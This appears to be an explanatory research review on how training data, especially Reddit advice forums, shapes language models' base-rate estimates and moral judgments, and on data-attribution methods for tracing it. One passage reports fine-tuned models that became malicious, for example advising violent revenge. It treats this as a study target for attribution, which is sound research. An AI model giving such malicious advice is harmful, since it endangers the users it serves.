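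When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that largely agreed with the survey (average correlation 0.81). The material they wrote shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers asked in English about India, Kenya or Nigeria.

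Part of the gap comes from the format, since a story's main character usually has one gender, while a survey allows the answer "equally". When the researchers put both kinds of answer on the same three-point scale, about three quarters of the gap remained. A habit of always choosing the more common gender can't fully explain it either, because that would also produce more female characters in roles usually held by women. The researchers note that the models' share of male characters is close to the 75% that earlier studies found in film and television. The models may have learned whom to write about from scripts, even though they learned who does a job from surveys and statistics.

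Something similar could happen with advice, although none of these experiments tested it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the women who send a certain message have a controlling husband. An assistant that always wrote for the most likely case would treat all of them as having an ordinary quarrel, and if the share were 60%, it would treat all of them as living with a controlling husband. It could state either percentage correctly when asked and still give many of them bad advice. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns against using a model's stated probabilities to predict what it will produce. An assistant can avoid the problem by discussing both possibilities in one reply.

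General statements in advice are also a poor guide to the frequencies a model has learned. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, found that models' ratings of how common a property is correlate well with people's (0.79 to 0.87, after averaging over similar models). But whether a model accepts a general statement also depends on whether the property is characteristic of the group, so most of the larger models they tested rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even though most Canadians are. An assistant that writes "controlling men check their partners' phones" may therefore be describing what it treats as characteristic of controlling men, not how many of the men who check a phone are controlling.

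### Intimate life remains untested

No published study seems to compare models' figures for infidelity, abuse, estrangement or divorce with survey data. The Epidemiology benchmark includes none of these subjects, and the closest studies measure other things. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to the World Values Survey, including questions about norms on casual sex and on a man beating his wife. The simulated answers varied less than real people's on every question. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) reports that four models differed widely in how often they found emotional and psychological abuse in the same stories, but doesn't compare those rates with how common abuse is.

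A test of a model's estimates would need to state the behavior, population and period exactly, because published figures vary with all three. *Infidelity among parents in committed relationships during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a General Social Survey estimate that about 10% of married Americans are sexually unfaithful in a given year. *Narcissistic traits as mediators* cites a representative sample of US adults in which 25.7% had experienced a partner's infidelity. Either 10% or 26% could therefore be a correct answer, depending on the question. *The prevalence of intimate partner violence in Australia* cites estimates that 27% or 30% of women worldwide experience physical or sexual violence from a partner in their lifetime, at least twice the World Health Organization's figure for a single year. *Explaining the prevalence of marital conflict* cites US divorce figures from 25% to 50%,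 depending on the source and the period.

Secret searches of a partner's phone would be a good place to start, because Pew measured both how many people do this and how many find it acceptable. Researchers could ask a model for both percentages, for all partnered adults and for each age group. They could then have it answer as individual people, write stories about couples, and reply to messages in the style of r/relationship_advice. Human readers would count how often a search took place in the stories and how often the replies assumed a wider pattern of control. For comparison, the researchers would need the same counts from real forum threads and a survey of how often such searches are part of a pattern of control.

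If the model's stated figures matched the survey's but its stories and replies matched the forum's, it would have learned the base rates without using them in its writing. If its stated figures also matched the forum's, it would probably have learned the forum's rates as the real ones. Running the test on both versions of Olmo 3 would show whether the gap appears before or after post-training.

The researchers would have to try several wordings, since small changes in a question can affect the answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that asking models to attach weights to several estimates raised their errors by 2 to 4 percentage points. Under-reporting makes the survey figures uncertain too. A model may also have memorized Pew's published results, so the test should include a survey published after the model's training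 cutoff.

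## How data attribution works and how reliable it is

If a model's estimates matched the frequencies in forum threads, the forum would be a likely source, but the match wouldn't prove it. Novels and news reports probably overrepresent controlling husbands too, so a model could reach a similar figure without learning it from a forum. Data attribution methods, which fall into three main families, estimate which training documents are responsible for a model's behavior.

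| Family | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A set of documents to leave out, and the means to train the model again | The change in the model's behavior |
| Influence functions | The trained model, its training documents, and a query (a text whose probability the researcher wants to explain) | A score for each document that estimates the effect of removing it |
| Text matching | A model's answer and a searchable copy of the training data | Documents that share wording with the answer |

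### Retraining without a set of documents

The direct test is to train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without a set of documents S. The effect of removing S is then

effect of removing S = f(model trained without S) − f(model trained on everything)

where f is whatever the researcher measures, such as the share of husbands the model says are controlling. If the first model says 8% and the second says 20%, the documents in S raised the estimate by 12 percentage points.

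Training models with and without the documents in question is the standard for judging other attribution methods, but it is rarely affordable for a large model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a typical case, searched an open corpus for documents that strongly activate certain features inside models. It does not establish that the documents caused the features, because the researchers could not afford to train the models needed for that comparison.

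Chance is another problem, because two models trained on the same text in different orders will differ slightly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this randomness strongly influences the measured effect of a single document. Detecting a small effect therefore requires several training runs with the documents and several without them.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish removing a document, changing its weight and replacing one mixture of text with another, and warn that an estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others. Replacing forum threads with counseling manuals, for example, would measure the difference between forums and manuals. They also suggest short trials near the end of training, which take less compute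 than retraining from scratch. But a model trained on a forum until then may have already learned how often different situations appear in it, so omitting the forum at the end could miss most of its effect.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining. It calculates what would happen if the document counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates to removing it completely. The usual formula is

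influence = ∇L(query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)

L is the training penalty, −log p. The last term, the document's gradient, lists, for each of the model's parameters, how the penalty on that document would change if that parameter increased slightly. It shows which way training on the document moved the parameters.

The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average penalty on the training data curves as the parameters move. Multiplying the document's pull by the inverse of H gives a shift in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the penalty curves more sharply. The query's gradient converts that shift into a change in the penalty on the query. A positive score means that removing the document would raise this penalty, so the document made the query more probable. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the predicted change in the penalty.

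A model with a single parameter p, the probability that a post describes a controlling husband, illustrates the calculation. If 380 of 1,000 training posts describe one, training sets p to 0.38. The gradient of such a post is −1/p, or −2.63, and the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 4.24. Removing one of these posts should change p by −2.63 ÷ 4.24 ÷ 1,000, or −0.00062, to 0.37938. Retraining on the other 999 posts gives 379 ÷ 999, the same to five decimal places. If the query is another post about a controlling husband, its gradient is also −2.63, so the removal raises its penalty by −2.63 × −0.00062, or 0.0016.

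For a model with 100 million parameters, H would have 10 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate H. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- GradSim leaves out the curvature and scores a document by how similar its gradient is to the query's. It is the cheapest of the three.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of the training documents and the queries. It also reduces the weight of directions that dominate the queries' gradients, since these say little about any particular query.
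- K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer of the model at a time, as the product of two much smaller tables. One describes the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. In theory this comes closest to the true curvature.

Even an exact calculation could be wrong, because the formula assumes that training has minimized the penalty. Developers usually stop training a large model before that point, and the standard fixes to the formula change what it estimates.

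Other methods estimate a training example's effect from the recorded training steps instead of only the finished model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by leaving one example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the training. For GPT-2, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.37–0.48 when the formula assumed a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) than the one used in training, and 0.73–0.84 when it matched the real optimizer. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, matching the optimizer raised the correlation from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67, depending on the size of the training steps. Accurate estimates therefore require details of the training run that most companies keep secret.

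### Finding matching text with OLMoTrace

Text matching does not use gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models with all of that model's training data. For the largest model, this is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training text.

The system uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, the system finds where the rest of the answer would fall in this order. The longest match must be next to that place, so the system doesn't have to try every possible phrase length.

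It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if more contain it. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favors documents sharing many words with the text, especially rare ones. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. In an early version, a human expert gave the top-ranked documents an average of 1.9 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3.

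Suppose an OLMo model tells a user, "You do not need his permission to live your life." OLMoTrace might find that sentence in a forum thread, which would show that the model could have learned it there. But the model might have written the same sentence without that thread, because it had learned from many others with similar wording. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't interpret the retrieved documents as causes of an answer.

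The opposite error, missing text that did influence the answer, is more likely with base rates. A model could learn from 10,000 differently worded posts that husbands are often controlling, then write an answer that shares no long phrase with any of them. The index can also count how often a phrase occurs in the training data, but the count doesn't show what the model learned from that text.

### A test with a known source

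Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the text from which a model learned something. For each property they chose, they trained a pair of models, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus with that property filtered out. The models used the GPT-2 design and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The largest amount is about 0.1% of what Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. With reflexive pronouns, for example, the models had to give "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself". The others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For these, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both places. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the places, unless that place was too common. A model got credit for a fact only if it chose the right answer in three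 differently worded sentences.

The researchers then looked only at items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed text was evidently the source of the full model's success on them. For each item, they scored about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The last two columns of the table show what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the removed property.

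| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Best influence method | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | K-FAC, 86% | Lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | K-FAC, up to 51% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | K-FAC, up to 51% | About the same |
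| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | K-FAC, 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 19% | 15% | TrackStar, 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | TrackStar, 26% | Lower |

The table covers the models trained on the most text. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest. In most of the tests, sentences with the property scored higher on average than those without it. A method can therefore give the right group higher scores on average even when most of its top-ranked documents are from outside that group.

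Many of the top sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link "boy" to a masculine word. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a study in which Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences of this indirect kind. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some of the indirect evidence had an effect.

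For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top sentences contained both parts of the fact, while 66% contained just one, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments partly to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

A similar search for the texts that shaped what a model learned about controlling husbands might return some about husbands and some about control, but relatively few about both. A researcher who counted only posts about controlling husbands would then miss many of the texts that influenced the model.

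The filtered models scored only about 3 or 4 percentage points lower on facts, which also shows how hard it is to remove information. Most of the facts the full models had learned could therefore still be recovered from the remaining text or guessed correctly. Each model was trained only once, and the test was designed for properties found in specific sentences. Base rates are harder because they depend on the proportions of many different texts.

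### Keyword search and concepts

Earlier studies found that keyword search could beat influence scores at finding facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues in which BM25, a keyword search method, did better than a gradient-based method on facts that a model had just learned. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was also better than the influence method TrackStar at retrieving text that states a fact. In a third study, of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

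These results don't necessarily mean that influence functions failed, because the two methods have different targets. Keyword search is meant to find documents that state a fact, while influence functions are meant to find documents that changed the model, and a document can do one without the other. The controlled test is more informative because retraining had confirmed where the model's success came from. Keyword search did worse on facts in that test partly because the researchers subtracted the scores for a wrong answer. In a sentence about Paris and France, this cancels the match on "Paris" and leaves only the match on "France". Without the subtraction, keyword search (BM25) improved substantially.

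The choice of attribution method can change which documents appear responsible for a model's output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents when they used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreed little when they used different kinds. A finding about the influence of forum threads would therefore be more convincing if it held across methods that use different kinds of information.

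A single query also contains much besides the behavior of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query's penalty with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as malice. In one example, a fine-tuned model advised a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to data about crime, conspiracy theories and oppression.

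The researchers tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning models on equal parts harmless data and harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the examples it scored highest and trained again, which reduced malicious answers more than removing the examples that ordinary influence functions scored highest. Both methods took about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, while a simpler method that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept took 57 seconds. The simpler method sometimes failed when the training data was very different from the behavior tested, as when training on incorrect school mathematics made a model give malicious answers.

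A researcher could define a direction for controlling behavior in the same way. This would find text that activates the concept, whether or not the text raises the model's estimate of how common controlling behavior is. A survey reporting that few husbands are controlling might activate the concept strongly and still lower that estimate. To study base rates, the researcher would need a direction that tracks the estimate.

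### Why one post tells so little

In the one-parameter example, removing a post lowered the estimate from 38% to 37.94%. With a million posts instead of a thousand, the change would be a thousand times smaller, and random differences between training runs would hide it. Yet removing all the posts about controlling husbands would lower the estimate to zero. A group of posts can therefore determine the result even though each post has almost no effect by itself.

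The obvious solution is to add up the influence scores of all the documents in a group. The same example shows how this goes wrong:

| Posts about controlling husbands removed | Estimate predicted by adding scores | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 380 | 37.94% | 37.94% |
| 190 of 380 | 26% | 23% |
| All 380 | 14% | 0% |

The sum is too small because each score assumes that all the other posts are still there. As posts are removed, each remaining one makes up a larger share of the corpus, so removing it has a larger effect.

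Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same tendency in real data. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples and retrained simple classifiers. The summed scores usually underestimated the effect of removing a group but ranked the groups very well, with correlations of 0.89–0.99. They also showed mathematically that this agreement need not hold in general. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) expresses the average effect of deleting a group as the sum of the individual influences plus a remainder, so the sum is reliable only when the remainder is small.

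The ranking can fail when the documents in a group resemble one another, as threads in an advice forum do. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of data and small models. The correlation between summed scores and the results of retraining ranged from strong to nearly zero. They then added a term for each pair of examples that measures whether the two affect the query in similar ways, which raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The term corrects for how the query responds to a large shift in the parameters, but it doesn't change the estimate of the shift. It would not fix the predictions in the table above, because their error is in that estimate.

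They also used the scores to choose 5% of a large collection of examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing by individual scores gave an average of 57 on seven tests, compared with 63 for a random choice, presumably because many of the chosen examples taught the same thing. Adding the extra term raised the average to 67. This is good evidence that overlap between examples matters in a language model, though it doesn't test how accurately the method measures the effect of a forum.

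Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out in the group's total. Suppose half the threads in a forum raise a model's estimate of how common controlling husbands are and half lower it by the same amount. The total is zero, the same as for a gardening forum that has no effect on the estimate. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, divide a group into clusters with similar effects to find such cases. So far they have tried this only on small image models and simple classifiers.

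Toxic language is a real example of a behavior with many sources. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small language model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Reducing the influence of particular tokens during training worked much better, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Whole documents were too large a unit because many contained only a few harmful words in otherwise ordinary text.

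### How to score a subreddit

Several of these methods can produce a figure for a group such as r/relationship_advice, but the figures mean different things.

| Method | Score for the subreddit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Change in the model's estimate when all its threads are missing | Cost |
| Datamodel | Average effect of including it, from many models trained on random selections of sources | Requires many training runs, so probably only small models |
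| Summed influence | Total of its threads' scores | Often too small, and unreliable when threads are similar |
| Influence with pair terms | The same total, corrected for overlap | Checked against retraining only on small models |
| Concept Influence | Total effect of its threads on a concept | Checked only for fine-tuning data |
| Text matching | Number of its threads that share phrases with an answer | Measures no effect |

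A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's behavior from which data it was trained on. It usually has one term for each training example, but it could instead have one for each source. With 20 sources, for instance, a researcher might train 60 small models on random halves of them, then fit the formula to the models' estimates of how common controlling husbands are. This measures each source's effect directly, although a small model may learn base rates differently from a large one.

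Estimating the influence of a large group of threads takes less computation when a random sample stands in for all of them. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas at many points in the training of the Pythia models. They measured how far each text moved the parameters towards their final values. Literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later. This suggests that scores from the finished model alone could miss what a forum contributed early, though the study didn't measure influence on any particular belief.

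Thread counts are a poor substitute for any of these scores. Koh and colleagues grouped a set of language examples by writer and found that a writer's influence on the classifier was unrelated to how many examples they had contributed. A small subreddit with unusual stories could likewise affect a model more than a large one that repeats what other sources contain.

This overlap between forums also complicates retraining. Removing r/relationship_advice might change the model little if r/relationships stays in the corpus, because the two forums contain similar stories. A researcher who removed each forum separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The test should therefore include a model trained with both forums removed, and ideally one trained without any advice forums.

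## What tracing and retraining show about the origin of judgments

No published study appears to have removed advice forums from a corpus, retrained a model, and measured how it judges quarrels or estimates how common they are. Several studies have tested parts of this, and most suggest that pretraining shapes judgments more than fine-tuning does, but they measured moral reasoning, thinking errors and stereotypes, not base rates.

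### Training text that matches moral answers

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the training text behind a model's moral reasoning. They had Ai2's OLMo 2 32B reason step by step about moral problems and then give a verdict. One problem was whether someone has a good excuse for no longer exercising with a trainer who is taking a break from overwork. They ran 26,382 English answers through the phrase-matching system OLMoTrace and counted how many matching documents came from each stage of training.

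| Stage | Share of matching documents |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 2.8% |

Pretraining supplies almost all of a model's training text, so it would supply almost all of the matches even if every stage were equally relevant. The smallest OLMo 2 model, for example, had about 4,000 billion tokens of pretraining and 51 billion of midtraining, so midtraining was about 1.3% of the two combined, not far from its share of the matches. Post-training text is much scarcer. If it made up 0.1% of all training text (an assumed figure), its 2.8% share of the matches would be 28 times its share of the text.

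The table is therefore weak evidence for either pretraining or post-training as the source of moral judgments. Post-training text resembles a chatbot's explanations, so it would match them more often wherever the judgments came from. Some of the matching phrases were only reasoning markers such as "Step 1:" or parts of the required answer format.

Matching phrases made up only about 3% of the text in the answers, and no more in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from many sources rather than copying verdicts. But they capped the density of matches at 5% in their search, which may have ruled out a much higher figure. Phrase matching also misses norms learned from many differently worded replies, so the result is consistent with forums having a strong influence or none.

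The pages that matched most often included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, an online debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog. None of the top ten was a Reddit thread. Many of the test questions came from sets built around ethical theories, which favors pages that use the same terms. Questions about a husband and a phone might well match different pages.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

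In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied the training to test whether a model's cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning) come from the base model or from the example answers used in fine-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own usual examples and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set choices such as the order of the examples, and so produced twelve models.

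The study tested 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. In the anchoring test, for example, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if adding the number moves the answer towards it.

The original fine-tuned versions of the two models had opposite biases on some tests. On one, which measures whether prior beliefs distort judgments of logical arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models positive ones.

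The researchers then checked whether models had more similar scores across all the biases when they shared a base model or when they shared fine-tuning data. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. The base model mattered more, but even the groups that shared one overlapped heavily. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, fine-tuned by other people, showed the same pattern.

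This is good evidence that fine-tuning on new examples doesn't easily replace what a base model has learned. It is weaker evidence about the role of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size, design and training procedure. Itzhak and colleagues note that pretraining one model on different corpora would separate these causes, but they considered it too expensive. They tested only fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training might change more.

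### Moral distinctions inside base models

A base model may already distinguish kinds of moral problem before anyone trains it to give advice. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by comparing the internal activity of seven base models with that of their post-trained versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

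For each moral concern, they used about 200 short scenarios to find a direction in the model's internal activity, much as Lepori and colleagues did for probable and improbable events. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern and checked whether posts about care lay further along the care direction than other posts.

All five concerns were separable in all seven base models, though the separation was often modest and, in the weakest cases, only slightly better than chance. Post-training changed it in different ways. For instance, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the direction for a concern to a model's activity shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

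A model can recognize a moral concern without holding a particular norm about it. Two models could both represent the story of the husband who times his wife's shopping as being about care and authority, even if one blames him and the other excuses him. Testing the directions on Reddit posts also doesn't show that the models learned them from Reddit, since novels and newspapers discuss the same concerns.

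### Social bias with and without Reddit

The closest existing test of removing forum text measured stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 copies of models saved during or after training, using two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, one sentence says that Italy is known for being full of lazy people, and the other says diligent people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall tendency.

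In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotypes appeared mostly during the first 7% of pretraining. Its stereotype scores then changed little, even during post-training. Models also favored a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text. This suggests that they learned stereotypes as part of learning which words go together.

The researchers also compared 25 models from *DataDecide* (2025), a public collection of models that share a design but were trained on different mixtures of text. Each of the 25 has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. One pair was trained on Dolma 1.7, a later version of Ai2's Dolma corpus, one model with its Reddit portion and the other without. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

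| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% (53.8–58.5) | 61.0% (58.9–63.1) |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% (53.9–58.7) | 60.4% (58.3–62.5) |
| DCLM web pages | 59.2% (56.8–61.5) | 61.9% (59.9–64.0) |
| DCLM, top 3% for educational value | 52.0% (49.6–54.4) | 60.0% (57.9–62.1) |

Removing Reddit changed the scores by 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since ten runs of a smaller model that differed only in their seed had standard deviations of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Filtering for educational value lowered the CrowS-Pairs score much more, by about 7 points. In the test by Wettig and colleagues, a filter of this type also removed most text about social life, but it changes so much else that the drop can't be attributed to the loss of that text.

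These results don't rule out an effect of Reddit on how models judge relationships. Reddit was only about 3% of Dolma, advice forums are a small part of Reddit, and copies of the same threads may have remained among the web pages. A model's stereotypes about Italians are also a poor measure of how it views jealous husbands. Scores for gender stereotypes, which are more relevant to advice about couples, did move closer to 50% in both tests without Reddit. But this comparison used only one training run per mixture, and scores for single types of stereotype vary more between runs than the totals do.

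### Adding assertive or hedged text

Researchers can also add text and measure what changes. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) did this with short passages about animals to test which kinds of wording affect a model's norms. They wrote 100 pairs of passages for each of ten features of wording. The passages in each pair described the same situation but differed in one feature, such as whether a trapped animal was "trembling, frightened" or "motionless". They fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on the passages with the feature and on those without it, using five seeds.

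The test of norms used 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two prepared answers. One answer favored animal welfare, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The score is the pro-welfare answer's average log probability per token minus the other answer's, so a higher score means the model favors the pro-welfare answer more. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

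| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty") | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluation ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Story structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present tense and "right now" | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003* | No significant effect |
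| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

*Not statistically significant.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text that asserts it, but not from text that describes a scene. The results for moral vocabulary support this, since a passage that calls neglect a form of cruelty states a norm. The results for certainty are harder to explain this way. In the published example, the confident passage makes only a factual claim, that sensors have confirmed a trapped animal. Certainty also had almost no effect on Mistral, although hedging, which is nearly its opposite, did have an effect.

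Assertive text didn't always strengthen the models' original norms either. Before fine-tuning, both models favored the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score fell from 0.774 to 0.688 after training on confident passages and to 0.496 after training on tentative ones, so the difference of 0.192 in the table reflects a smaller drop with confident text. Training on passages with moral vocabulary raised the score to 0.891.

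Replies on advice forums have many of the features at the top of the table. "You do not need his permission to live your life" states a norm with certainty, and voters on r/relationship_advice favor that style. If the results carry over, a blunt reply would affect a model's norms more than a cautious one of the same length. The posts themselves are mostly first-person descriptions, so they might affect norms less. But the results may not carry over, because 100 passages at the end of training are very different from a few threads among trillions of tokens. The study also didn't measure base rates. A vivid description of a controlling husband could raise a model's estimate of how common such husbands are without changing how it judges them.

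### How to test the effect of advice text

Researchers could begin with existing models. *DataDecide* invites others to run new tests on its models, so researchers could ask the versions trained with and without Reddit about phone searches, break-ups and blame. This would require no new training, but it would measure the effect of Reddit as a whole. Isolating the effect of advice forums would require training new models on at least four versions of a corpus.

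| Version | Advice threads | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Posts and replies | None |
| Posts only | Posts without replies | Threads from unrelated subreddits |
| No advice, other Reddit | None | Threads from unrelated subreddits |
| No advice, other sources | None | Novels, survey reports and counseling manuals about relationships |

All four versions should have the same number of tokens, because otherwise a model without advice threads would also have had less training. Comparing the first two versions would show what the replies contribute, and comparing the second and third would show what the posts contribute. These comparisons would test whether posts mainly affect base rates and replies mainly affect norms. The last version would show whether other writing about relationships leads to different beliefs.

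Researchers would have to remove r/relationship_advice, r/relationships, r/AmItheAsshole and similar forums, along with copies and retellings on other websites. A fifth version with extra advice threads, perhaps 5% of the corpus, would help if the normal amount had too small an effect to detect.

Training runs of a suitable size are already common. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 150 million to 530 million parameters on 3.2 to 10.5 billion tokens, with Reddit as one of five separate sources. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, kept the number of tokens equal between versions, and then fine-tuned each model. *Dolma* (2024) compared ways of selecting text by training models with 1.2 billion parameters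 on up to 150 billion tokens.

A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would be a reasonable starting point. One run takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish a run in about 83 hours. Training four versions with five seeds each would take about 1,700 processor-hours, which a university group could probably afford.

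With five seeds, the researchers could detect only fairly large effects. If scores varied between seeds as much as they did on CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/5), or about 0.8 points. They could then distinguish a difference of 3 points from chance, but not one of half a point.

#### Measuring base rates

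Small base models often can't answer questions reliably. Yahia and colleagues found that many copies saved before midtraining didn't give valid answers to multiple-choice questions, even with five solved examples in the prompt. Researchers could instead have each model complete a sentence about what percentage of partnered Americans have secretly searched a partner's phone, and compare the probabilities it gives to different percentages. Pew's 34% is a reference point, but the difference between versions matters more because it would show what the advice threads changed.

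The models should also continue several hundred neutral openings, such as "My husband picked up my phone and", some written like forum posts and others like novels or news reports. Readers who don't know which model wrote each text would count how many husbands turn out to be controlling. If training on advice threads raised the count only in forum-style text, the model would have learned the forum's frequencies without applying them to other kinds of writing.

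A null result would be hard to interpret unless the test could detect a frequency that a model had definitely learned from the forum. Researchers could check this by training one more model on advice threads in which they had changed a harmless detail, so that a third of the couples owned a parrot. If this model didn't write about parrots more often than the others, the test would be too weak to detect the forum's influence on more important matters.

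#### Measuring norms

To test norms, the researchers need disputes that none of the models has seen. The 2,939 posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected from r/AmItheAsshole, which appeared between January and March 2025, would work if the training text ended before then. But a model trained without the forum wouldn't know what "YTA" means and might do badly for that reason alone. The researchers would therefore need to rewrite the posts as ordinary stories and ask plainly who was at fault.

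*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) shows that these posts are hard to disguise. A language model rewrote posts to remove the forum's vocabulary and structure, then checked three times whether each one still seemed to come from there. Only 7.2% went unrecognized in all three checks, leaving 1,618 dilemmas. This small share may not represent the forum's usual disputes, so it would be better to use all the rewritten posts and report the unrecognized ones separately.

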